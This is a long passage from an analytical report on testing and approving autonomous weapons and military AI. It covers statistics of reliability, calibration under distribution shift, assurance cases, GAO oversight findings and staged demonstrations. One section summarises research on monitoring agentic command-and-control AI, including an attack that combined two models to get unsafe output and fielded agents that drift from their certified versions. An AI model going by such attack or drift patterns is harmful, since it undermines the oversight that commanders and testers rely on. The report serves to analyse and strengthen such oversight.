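A system's accuracy can vary widely with conditions. According to the Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, which cites Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Anyone who had seen only the 60% figure would have expected twice the accuracy that the system achieved in snow. The figures are more than two years old and describe a tool that advised analysts, so they are weak evidence about current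 software.

Even an accurate recogniser can raise mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers, and a recogniser detects 95% of launchers but wrongly flags 5% of everything else. On average, it will flag 9.5 launchers and 49.5 other vehicles, so only about 16% of the vehicles it flags will be launchers. An autonomous weapon that attacked every flagged vehicle would mostly attack the wrong ones.

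This can happen without the recogniser malfunctioning. If half the vehicles in a test set were launchers, 95% of the same recogniser's alerts would be correct. Testers have good reason to use such a set, because otherwise they would need an enormous number of vehicles to include enough launchers. But that 95% figure applies only where half the vehicles are launchers.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand would make about 91% of the alerts correct in the original area. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would, by the formula above, require testing 2,995 vehicles that are not launchers without a single false alarm. The commander can also choose an area where launchers are more common. If 10 of 100 vehicles there are launchers, about 68% of the unimproved recogniser's alerts would be correct. Good intelligence about what is on the road may therefore improve the accuracy of alerts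 as much as a better recogniser would.

### When conditions change

The snow in the example is manageable because testers saw it and recorded it. Distribution shift is more dangerous when nobody knows which difference between testing and use matters. During training, a neural network learns to use any feature that separates the labelled images, including accidental ones. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes many confident errors to fine visual detail, which changes easily between settings. For example, a network may classify a vehicle by the noise in the image instead of the vehicle's shape, in which case it can perform very well until someone changes the camera.

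The US Air Force had this problem with an experimental target recogniser in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson said that the recogniser first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data.

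Defense One reported this as a test result, although Military Times later described it as performance "in real conditions". The report relies on one officer's rough spoken account, which did not include the number of images. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change made performance worse. Still, the good result under the first set of conditions did not predict performance under the second.

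More varied training data would help, but armed forces often don't have it. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, linked such failures to training sets with too many images from one viewpoint. A carmaker can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians, but nobody can easily photograph an enemy's missiles from every angle. Developers therefore increasingly generate artificial images, which have to resemble real ones.

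Testing can narrow the range of conditions in which a weapon works. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time it does badly, engineers adjust it and test it again. These adjustments fit the weapon to Europe, so its test scores there rise, but it may get worse in the tropics even though its training data included them. The example gives commanders reason to check where engineers tuned a weapon as well as where its training data came from.

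Reliability is harder to establish against an enemy, because he can choose the conditions. Suppose a recogniser works on 99% of vehicles and fails on the 1% that carry a certain kind of netting. Tests correctly show 99% reliability, but if the enemy notices the weakness and puts the netting on every vehicle, the success rate falls towards zero even though the software is unchanged. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, also warns that enemies may feed a system false data or exploit its predictable behaviour to trick it. Testers can use a team to play the enemy, as the American directive's requirement for adaptive opponents suggests they should. The team may find weaknesses, but its results do not show how likely a real enemy is to find others.

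### The machine's own confidence

Many recognisers attach a confidence score to each classification, and a weapon can be set to fire only when the score is above, say, 0.9. This score is different from the testers' statistical confidence, which concerns the evidence from all the trials together. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the classifications are correct, so that about nine in ten of those scored 0.9 are right. Researchers measure calibration by sorting classifications into bands by score, finding the gap in each band between the average score and the share that is correct, and averaging the gaps. For the Air Force recogniser, the gap was roughly 65 percentage points. A threshold of 0.9 would have offered little protection, because the system gave scores of about 0.9 while three in four of its classifications were wrong.

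Recent experiments confirm that a system well calibrated in one setting may be poorly calibrated in another. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a network trained on two collections of digit images and tested on a third. Its calibration error rose from about 1.5 to 16.2 percentage points. Digits are far easier to recognise than camouflaged vehicles, so a military system might do worse, although the experiment cannot show by how much. More elaborate methods of estimating uncertainty have the same weakness. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which the calibration of several popular methods, including one that combines several networks' outputs, worsened markedly under distribution shift.

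Engineers can often correct the scores. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) tests a method in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels, chosen to contain the right one with a stated probability. Across 328 combinations of settings, carrying the calibration over unchanged to new conditions fell more than one percentage point short of the best available comparison in only 11, all with partly trained networks and badly degraded images. An adjusted method made up the shortfall in all 11 without labelled images from the new conditions, but its sets were 1.82 times as large on average. A set containing both "tank" and "lorry" may accurately reflect the classifier's uncertainty, but someone has to decide what a weapon should do in such cases before it can attack on that basis.

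Improving a detector's confidence scores also does not correct its mistakes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses one study in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in foggy street scenes, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another study, when a detector was applied to a new set of road images, most of its errors were missed objects. Both studies set their thresholds on data from the original conditions, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

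Confidence scores that match how often the system is right would still be useful in an autonomous weapon, because it could hold fire when its confidence is low. This would prevent some wrongful attacks, but the weapon would also miss some valid targets. That tradeoff is usually worth it for a munition hunting vehicles near a town, but it may not be for a ship under missile attack. Someone has to choose the confidence level required to fire for each use, and test it under those conditions.

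### Updates and shared flaws

Test results apply to the version tested. Retraining the recogniser to work better in snow may make it worse in fog, because the same numerical settings serve both. A weapon that needs 299 trials without a failure to show 99% reliability would need nearly 1,200 a year if its developers updated it quarterly and nobody could show that the old results still applied. The number of trials is a reason to retest selectively. Because updates can change performance, there is also reason to be wary of a success rate reported without a version number.

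Performance can also change while the software stays the same. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, note that sensors can degrade and input data can drift away from what the system was built for. They call for new checks at intervals or after particular events, and under their framework any declaration that a system is fit for use depends on those checks continuing.

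Copies of a weapon all carry the same software, so, as Scharre points out, a flaw in one is likely to be present in every other. Consider 100 munitions, each with a 1% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the average is one failure, and the chance of six or more is about one in 2,000. If the 1% is instead the chance of meeting a condition that makes the shared software fail, the average is still one failure, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. A reliability figure of 99% fits both cases, but the difference matters greatly to a commander about to launch 100 munitions towards a front line with her own troops on it.

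Scharre gives the example of the F-22 fighter's first Pacific deployment, when eight aircraft suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line, according to a retired general he cites. The date line's location was well known, but tests had not revealed its effect on the software, and flying more aircraft over the United States would not have revealed it either. Similarly, launching fifty copies of a munition at one scene may provide good evidence about its motors and fuses, which differ between copies, but hardly more evidence about its recogniser than launching one.

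Testers cannot expect to remove every software error. Scharre quotes estimates of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous internal testing. Even at the lower rates, 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody could test every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones. Scharre recommends counting the damage that all the weapons of a type could do together before anyone could correct them.

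### Systems that plan and remember

Unlike a recogniser, agentic AI works through a chain of steps to meet a given objective, choosing what information to look for, using other software and sometimes passing tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to use such agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods can support such a promise. They interviewed a dozen experts and extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO sources. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them.

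Three of the assumptions are that testers can describe in advance the system's possible behaviour, its inputs and its connections to other systems. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that allocates forces and proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Testers following a conventional plan might class both as "unit reassignment" and test only one. The inputs are hard to describe in advance because the agent selects its own sources, and the connections are hard to describe because people can add tools and other agents after certification.

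Another three assumptions are about stability: that repeated trials are independent draws from the same process, that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and that the objective stays fixed. The trial-number formula is less reliable for agentic systems because each step feeds the next, so small variations accumulate. A chain of 20 steps, each 99% reliable and independent of the others, would succeed only 82% of the time, and the steps are not independent. Memory adds to the problem because an agent that keeps a naval task group's picture of its surroundings from one watch to the next also passes on its own inferences, mixed with real observations. It no longer behaves like the system that was tested, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version is the same.

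The last two assumptions are that results for single components still apply once engineers combine them, and that a human operator can supervise the whole system. On the first, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two AI models, but less than 3% of the time using either model alone. Although the experiment did not involve a command system, it shows that adding up component scores can badly understate the risk. Richard and colleagues also warn that fleets built on one or two underlying models may fail together from a shared cause, and they suggest buying from several suppliers.

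They think the published record cannot support a broad claim that a system is safe and effective. Narrower claims might be supportable if the methods mature, so they propose ten, leaving human supervision for later research. Three would require limiting the agent to a stated role and setting, judging its whole course of action as well as its final answer, and checking high-consequence actions against fixed rules before it takes them. Another three would require testers to tell real changes in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace the causes of those changes, and ensure that corrections reach every part of the system's memory in time. The other four cover combined agents: how they perform together compared with separately, what passes between them, where errors start and spread, and what new behaviour appears.

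Some of the evidence can come only from use. Richard and colleagues therefore propose that armed forces monitor the system in service, name an owner for each remaining uncertainty, and set conditions under which the evidence expires. Testers could keep a frozen copy of the certified system and feed it a sample of live inputs to see how far the fielded version has diverged from it. The decision to field the system then has to be renewed as the evidence ages.

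Richard and colleagues infer these weaknesses from how agents and tests work. They did not test a military system, and secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Many of the methods they discuss exist only in early research. They also exclude simple rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, so their paper does not assess a radar-hunting munition. Their case for giving evidence an expiry date is still strong, and it seems to apply equally to a weapon if engineers retrain its recognition model.

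### Making do with fewer trials

Nobody fires the 2,995 expensive munitions mentioned at the start of this section. Test engineers can reduce the number of trials by choosing them carefully, using what they already know and simulating the rest on a computer, but each of these methods replaces trials with an assumption.

In structured test design, testers choose trials to cover combinations of conditions. With four conditions, such as weather, terrain, target type and time of day, and three settings for each, there are 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings. This is efficient if failures come from single conditions or pairs, but Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this premise for agentic systems. The nine trials can miss a fault that appears only in snow, at dusk, against one type of vehicle. They are also too few to establish a high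 success rate.

Engineers can reduce the number of samples further by measuring how far a device exceeds the requirement, rather than only whether it passes. Benedict thought that about six samples might replace 1,200 if engineers measured a quantity such as performance margin and assumed that it followed a known statistical distribution. He also warned that using an assumed distribution to predict very rare outcomes could be grossly misleading. An igniter may have a physical quantity that varies smoothly, but it is harder to find one for a recogniser, whose output can change abruptly with a small change in the image.

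Bayesian statistics let engineers combine earlier evidence with new test results. If all reliabilities seemed equally likely before the test, n trials without failure give a probability of 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹ that the true reliability is above R. Earlier trials without failure add to the exponent. Suppose a previous version passed 200 such trials and engineers count them in full. They then need 98 new trials without failure for a 95% probability that reliability exceeds 99%, compared with 298 without the earlier data. If each old trial gets half weight, they need 198. The right weight depends on how similar the old version and its surroundings were to the new ones, which is an engineering judgement that the statistics cannot settle and that optimism can easily bias.

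Interpreting test results requires extra assumptions when a system performs several types of task. In *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, Rahrouh (2005) calculated how many tests such a system needs, assuming that the types of task are independent. That assumption may suit separate mechanical jobs, but it fits less well when one recognition program identifies tanks, launchers and radars, because a single software fault could affect all three.

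Analysts can also reweight old results to match new conditions. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) did this with road tests of self-driving cars, where later periods brought changes such as more U-turns and more large vehicles cutting in. After the correction, estimates from the first period differed from the measured results in two later periods by only 0.96% and 0.50%. In the snow example, the same method would change the forecast from the 88% average to 77.5% for a campaign fought half in snow. But analysts would need to know how much snow to expect and have results from some trials in snow. Reweighting cannot predict performance in snow from tests run entirely in the desert, or performance against a new enemy decoy that the tests did not include.

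Simulation saves the most testing, since a computer can run a million simulated attacks overnight. How much those runs show about the weapon depends on whether the simulation includes whatever would make the weapon fail, and Kapusta and colleagues warn that real conditions may differ significantly from simulated ones. Checking the simulation takes real trials, and the original formula applies to them. If 59 independent field trials all match the simulation's predictions, testers can say with 95% confidence that it predicts correctly at least 95% of the time in those conditions. That evidence alone does not justify using the simulation to certify a weapon as 99.9% reliable.

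Whether test results are good enough depends partly on the alternative. In a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, the National Academies held that a system's users have as much say in this as its developers and testers, and that users will compare the system with what they had before. A recognition system with a modest but well-established success rate may be worth having if the crew it would replace does worse in the same conditions. But this comparison requires results for both, and armed forces may have tested the machine far more carefully than the crew.

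Simulation is better suited to finding failures than to showing that a weapon works. A million successful runs may all rest on the same mistaken assumption, about snow for example. When a simulated run fails, testers can try to reproduce that specific failure on the range.

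## The documents that reach decision-makers

Few people who approve or use an autonomous weapon watch its trials. The rest read about them, often in a summary of a summary, and most of these documents were written for other readers. When testers on the range reproduce a failure first seen in simulation, a commander in another country learns about it only if someone writes it down and the document reaches her.

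### Test reports, reviews and manuals

Test reports are closest to the evidence. In the United States, the developer and the programme office run the early tests. Each service's operational test agency also has ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as it can arrange. The agency reports the version tested, the number and type of trials, the results and the test's limitations, such as the lack of a realistic jammer. The main readers are acquisition officials, who decide whether to buy more.

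Operational testers usually conclude by judging whether a weapon is "effective" and "suitable", largely against written requirements. If the requirements don't cover fog, they may call a weapon effective even though no one has flown it in fog. Their reports may also leave out the developer's early failures, which can be a good guide to where a design is weak.

Safety engineers look for possible accidents, such as a warhead exploding too early or a munition turning back towards its crew. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, they rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a more senior official has to accept the more serious risks. Because engineers can rarely estimate from past data how often software will fail, they rate it by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has. This rating determines how thoroughly they must analyse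 and test the software. Software that controls something lethal, with no opportunity for a person to step in, goes into the most demanding class.

Programme managers and safety boards are the main readers of safety reviews. A low risk rating for an autonomous weapon's software mostly shows that engineers completed the required checks, not how often the software fails. The review may also leave out attacks on the wrong target. If the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, engineers may treat the error as poor performance rather than an accident and leave it to the testers.

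Lawyers in a military service or defence ministry write the legal review opinion. They describe the weapon and its expected use, apply the relevant treaties and customary rules, and reach a conclusion, often with conditions. Governments tend to treat these opinions as confidential advice, so a commander may see only the conclusion. The opinion also cannot cover her specific attack, because the reviewer could not know, for example, what would be near a target radar at the time. If she hears that the lawyers have cleared the weapon, she knows only that it has some lawful uses, which may not include the one she is planning.

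Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review, and the file for that review contains test results, legal advice, safeguards and training plans. The service that wants the weapon prepares the file, and a few very senior officials and their staffs read it. The file can still be honest, but people who want approval redraft it several times and may weaken or remove a tester's doubts. Commanders normally receive the decision without the file.

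The manual is the document a commander is most likely to have. The developer usually drafts it, and the service adds its own tactics and training. It gives settings, procedures and warnings, but often leaves out the reasons or numbers behind them. A warning against use in heavy rain might mean that the weapon failed in one trial out of twenty, or that nobody tested it in those conditions. A commander with an enemy column approaching in a downpour might accept a 5% failure rate, but if there had been no trials, she would have to guess the rate.

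Machine-learning engineers have added two shorter documents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the first, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It describes what a model is for, which uses are out of scope and how well it performs under different conditions. The second, the data card, describes where the training data came from, who labelled it and what is missing, so it is a natural place to note that few images were taken in fog. The supplier usually writes both about its own product, and the readers are mostly other engineers.

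Model cards describe a model rather than the whole weapon that uses it. An experimental Air Force recognition model did badly in 2021 after switching from a sensor with an oblique view to one that looked almost straight down. A good card would have listed the oblique view among the conditions of use, but this would have helped only if the people who connected the new sensor had read it.

### An assurance case and its gaps

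An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into narrower claims that must be true, and gives evidence for each. The developer or programme office usually writes it, an independent assessor may check it, and the approving official tends to read the summary. It is more useful than a pile of reports because the writer has to explain why the test results apply to the intended use.

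In an invented case for a munition that finds and attacks armoured vehicles, the main claim is that the munition will wrongly attack no more than 1% of the civilian vehicles it encounters in a farming region where the army expects to fight.

| What has to be true | Evidence in the file | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The munition almost never attacks civilian vehicles | 299 independent trials without a wrong attack, 180 with lorries and 119 with cars and vans | No trials with farm machinery |
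| Civilian traffic in the region resembles the traffic in the trials | A survey of the roads in March | Nobody surveyed the fields at harvest |
| The fielded software is the software that testers tried | A version record from the final trial | Engineers have since retrained the recogniser |
| The munition stays inside its assigned area | 300 flights, a third of them with jammed navigation, all inside the area | None obvious |

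By the usual formula, 299 trials without a failure support the claim of 99% reliability at 95% confidence, but only for the mix of vehicles in the trials. Taken separately, the trials show at least 98.3% for lorries and 97.5% for cars and vans. They show nothing about combine harvesters, which are large, slow and sometimes tracked. If one in twenty civilian vehicles in the region is a harvester, and the munition mistakes half of them for armour, it will wrongly attack 2.5% of civilian vehicles even if it never mistakes a lorry or a car.

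A gap in testing can disappear from the documents without anyone writing anything false. Suppose a tester notes that the trials did not include agricultural vehicles. The assurance case records this as an assumption that civilian traffic consists of road vehicles, which was true in March. The official who summarises the case for approval writes "99% at 95% confidence, requirement met". In August, a commander planning an attack beside wheat fields sees only the summary, which doesn't mention agricultural vehicles.

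She needed the tester's note so that she could confine the munition to roads, check the fields from the air shortly before launch, or choose another weapon. The software change is easier to catch because anyone can compare two version numbers, but she can do this only if her documents include the number from the trials.

An author who tries to support a claim may stop looking for evidence against it. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The people who should have noticed treated the work as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with about 30 years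 of service was safe anyway.

The Nimrod was a crewed aircraft with a long record and physical dangers that engineers could inspect. An assurance case for a new weapon with a learned recogniser rests on far less experience, so it needs an assessor whose job is to look for reasons the claim might be false. The assessor's unresolved objections belong on the first page, since the approving official may read no further.

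### The GAO's review of ten projects

The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 review shows how much officials knew about some real projects. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the office surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each between June and August 2025. It updated the project summaries to March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies.

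GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* covers a range of Pentagon AI projects, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI, and is not limited to weapons. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, but officials told GAO that the real total was probably higher. The officials who answered the survey described their own projects.

Six projects had identified operational risks. The officials for the other four said their offices had identified none, and those answers are harder to interpret. A project may have no identified risks because it is harmless, because it is at an early stage or because nobody has looked. An approving official should generally find a specific list of risks more reassuring than a report that none were identified.

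Four officials also said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. A 2021 memorandum introduced the tenets, which cover areas including oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo rather than a department instruction, but that people building AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important. Requirements affect the later documents because testers measure a system against them. If no requirement calls for a record of why the system chose a target, a project can pass its tests without producing one.

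Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. The seven answers describe planned monitoring, not its results. Monitoring helps a commander only if the findings reach her, preferably as a correction to the manual.

GAO also found that the Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help these projects, had authority for ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

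The council where the services compare their work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO they had problems in that period that collaboration would have eased. If the council lapses again, the services could take longer to resolve differences in how they read the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. These differences matter to anyone who relies on another service's file, because the same word may refer to different checks. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October.

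Even with its posts filled, the division would face a tension in its task. Officials told GAO that it was meant to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers. The 2022 plan presents responsible AI as a way to overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy". Good evidence often overcomes hesitancy, and troops who refuse to use a sound system can die as a result. But when the evidence is poor, hesitancy is the correct response, and a division judged by the speed of adoption may find it hard to say so in writing.

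### Who checks the supplier

Suppliers write the model cards, run many of the early tests and draft the manuals. To check their work, a government needs independent staff and access to the system, and the Pentagon is short of both.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to be independent of the services that buy weapons. The office approves test plans for major programmes and gives the defense secretary and Congress its own assessment of the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, saying that some of its work was redundant. A later budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

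Hegseth's argument has some merit. The services run most of the trials themselves, so a smaller central office does not necessarily mean fewer trials, and a second review can delay a weapon without finding anything. But the cuts reduce the number of readers with no stake in the programme. Such a reader might notice a gap that a sponsor might not, such as a harvester missing from the trials. The remaining staff will have to choose which programmes to examine closely.

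The Pentagon's testing policies also had weaknesses that more staff alone would not fix. In December 2025, GAO found that the policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and collecting users' feedback throughout, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO made 13 recommendations. Early involvement affects the written record because testers who arrive late have to test whatever the requirements include.

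Access is harder to fix than staffing. Bot Mutiny reports that, in the GAO survey, the Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Testers can still run such a model on their own images and count the errors. But without the training data, they cannot easily tell whether some test images were also used in training, which would inflate the score, or whether nearly all the training pictures of a launcher came from one angle. They have to run many more tests to find such weaknesses.

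Companies have good reasons to protect data that competitors could use, so access depends on the contract. Project Maven officials told GAO that they struggled to work out which data and intellectual property rights they would need to preserve competition later. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes a civilian agency that could not share some model outputs with its partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. A similar omission in a weapons contract could stop one military service from showing another the results it relied on for approval.

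GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes cases across the federal government in which companies brought AI products to agencies that had not set specific requirements for them. An agency can get something useful this way, but if it then writes the requirements around the product, the tests are likely to confirm what the supplier already knew the product could do.

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Suppliers normally gain by claiming more reliability than they can show, so a warning that could lose a company business deserves attention. It is not conclusive, because a reputation for caution can also have commercial value. The warning was also general and did not include a failure rate for a particular weapon with particular sensors and limits. A model that is unfit to choose targets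 in a town might be adequate for a much narrower task.

The Pentagon's position was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI models. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 13 October the company asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon told CNBC it does not comment on pending litigation.

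There is a good case for letting governments, rather than their suppliers, choose among lawful weapons, because governments answer to voters. But even if the choice belongs to the government, the model it chooses may be unreliable. Tests of each weapon should determine whether the model is good enough for it, and the supplier's reasons for doubt are a sensible place to start. If suppliers expect trouble for putting such doubts in writing, the officials who approve weapons will see fewer of them.

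### Approving counter-drone weapons faster

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 sets out how to approve a weapon when time is short. The process relies on interim approvals, test data from other services, and legal reviews that generally take ten days. An autonomous interceptor could go through the same process.

Hegseth argued that slow approval also puts troops at risk, according to Kommersant's *Глава Пентагона поручил ускорить внедрение в армию систем борьбы с БПЛА*. He wrote that permission to connect, operate and train with counter-drone systems often gets stuck in slow and disconnected procedures, but added that the department would not neglect the law or safety. A spokesperson for the joint task force that leads this work told Vincent, in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026), that the task force "will not accept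 a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving ...".

The argument is strong where the threat is real and the base has no other defence. Suppose a base has a 1% chance each day of a damaging drone attack. The chance of at least one attack is about 84% over a 180-day approval process and about 26% over 30 days. An official who asks for another five months of tests accepts that added risk on behalf of the people at the base, and the usual paperwork does not require her to record it.

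The memorandum requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to give every obstacle to approval an owner, a timeline and a route to someone more senior. If an official does not act within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the defense secretary's office, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reports.

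Other parts of the policy should improve the evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that the task force adopted standard testing guidelines for counter-drone technology in March 2026. These make it easier for one base to use another's results. Under the memorandum, a delivered system counts as a success only when operators have the training, permissions and people to use it lawfully and safely. The ten days for legal review begin only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so they can delay the start if a file contains too little, provided they feel free to say so.

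Under the November version, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The reviews therefore pass through a body whose purpose is to get counter-drone systems into use. The change may only be a correction to an organisation chart, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain it.

How much a commander can infer from an approval depends on how likely officials were to refuse an unfit system. Suppose 80 of every 100 systems they consider are fit for use. Careful officials approve 95% of the fit systems and 20% of the unfit ones, or 76 fit systems and 4 unfit ones. A commander who receives an approved system can then be 95% confident that it is fit. Now suppose that pressure to approve raises those rates to 99% and 60%. Officials then approve about 79 fit systems and 12 unfit ones, and her confidence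 should fall to about 87%. If they approved everything, her confidence should be 80%, the same as it would be without the approval.

These numbers are invented, and the real effect of the memorandum on approval rates is unknown. In this example, the policy gives commanders three more fit systems, and all the fit ones sooner, but also eight more unfit ones. That may be a good trade-off for a jammer that sometimes fails to stop a drone, as long as the base keeps its other defences. It is much worse for an interceptor that might attack a light aircraft.

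A commander can reasonably take an interim approval to mean that someone with authority saw some test evidence and judged the risk low or manageable. A judgment of "manageable" may depend on a safeguard that she has to provide, such as an operator who watches for civilian aircraft. If she has nobody to spare for that job, the judgment does not apply to her base. She also needs the name of the test site and the software version to find out whether evidence gathered elsewhere is relevant to her conditions.

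Refusals may be more useful to her than approvals, because the signed explanation sent to the task force is likely to name a specific weakness. If the task force passed these explanations to every unit that later received the same system, commanders would have an account of its limits from someone who had reason to look for them.

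## Demonstrations, exercises and battlefield success rates

Some leaders who never read test reports have seen the weapon work at a range, in an exercise or in a video from the front. They can learn things by watching that documents leave out, such as how much trouble the crew has keeping the system running. But they rarely know how many other attempts there were or how those went.

### What a demonstration shows

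Testers try to find out how often a weapon works and when it fails, while demonstrators try to show that it can work. Demonstrators choose weather and targets that suit the weapon, rehearse the task, and run it once or a few times with engineers close by. They seldom report the rehearsals. A successful demonstration is evidence that the weapon can do the task, but weak evidence of how often it will. A promotional video needs only one hit, and a munition that hits its target a third of the time has an 87% chance of at least one hit in five attempts.

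Organisers have the most control over staged displays. In 2026 the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril sailed a 368-ton vessel autonomously off California for about three and a half hours, with the US and South Korean navies taking part. According to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, the companies reported that the vessel changed missions, worked with other vessels and responded to system failures. A Hyundai executive said this confirmed that it could handle "various real-world scenarios". But a fault that occurs on average once every hundred hours has only about a 3% chance of occurring in a trial that short.

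Weapon displays can be even shorter. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* (2026) reports that an uncrewed Saildrone vessel launched two missiles at the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026. By the usual formula, two successes in two trials show only that reliability is at least 22%, at 95% confidence. The developers claimed that the launches had reduced the risk of fitting much larger weapons to a bigger vessel. That may be true of the software and procedures the two vessels share, but the larger launcher and hull need their own trials.

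Displays influence what governments buy. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* that the US Navy picked Anduril for a programme to develop extra-large underwater vessels after the company finished the longest demonstration yet of such a craft. A long run is at least decent evidence of endurance. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) worry about polished stage presentations, where executives describe future wars that only their products can win. Policymakers who know little about AI then go home and argue for buying those products. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, do not measure how often this happens. But they point out that such presentations leave open how well a target detector works once its input data change.

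In competitive trials, several makers attempt the same task and an organiser keeps score, so failures are harder to hide, but the rules still affect who wins. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from Heron Systems beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated combat. The software always had the other aircraft's exact position, and it used head-on gun attacks that American safety rules forbid in training. The result is poor evidence of how the software would perform in an aircraft that has to find its opponent with real sensors.

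An exercise with an active opponent can expose weaknesses that the developers never considered. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how engineers spent six days training a robot to detect Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. But safety rules limit live fire and jamming in exercises, and few exercises include realistic civilian traffic.

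Combat removes those limits and so provides the most realistic evidence about a weapon, but successes are much harder to count. The target often lies behind enemy lines, where surveyors can't walk up to it afterwards as they can on a range.

### Drone boats off California

In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected it to speed up decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including in weapons. In April 2025 the Navy office that buys drone boats announced on LinkedIn that it had successfully demonstrated control software for BlackSea's boats. It called this "a major step forward", but three tests went wrong over the next three months.

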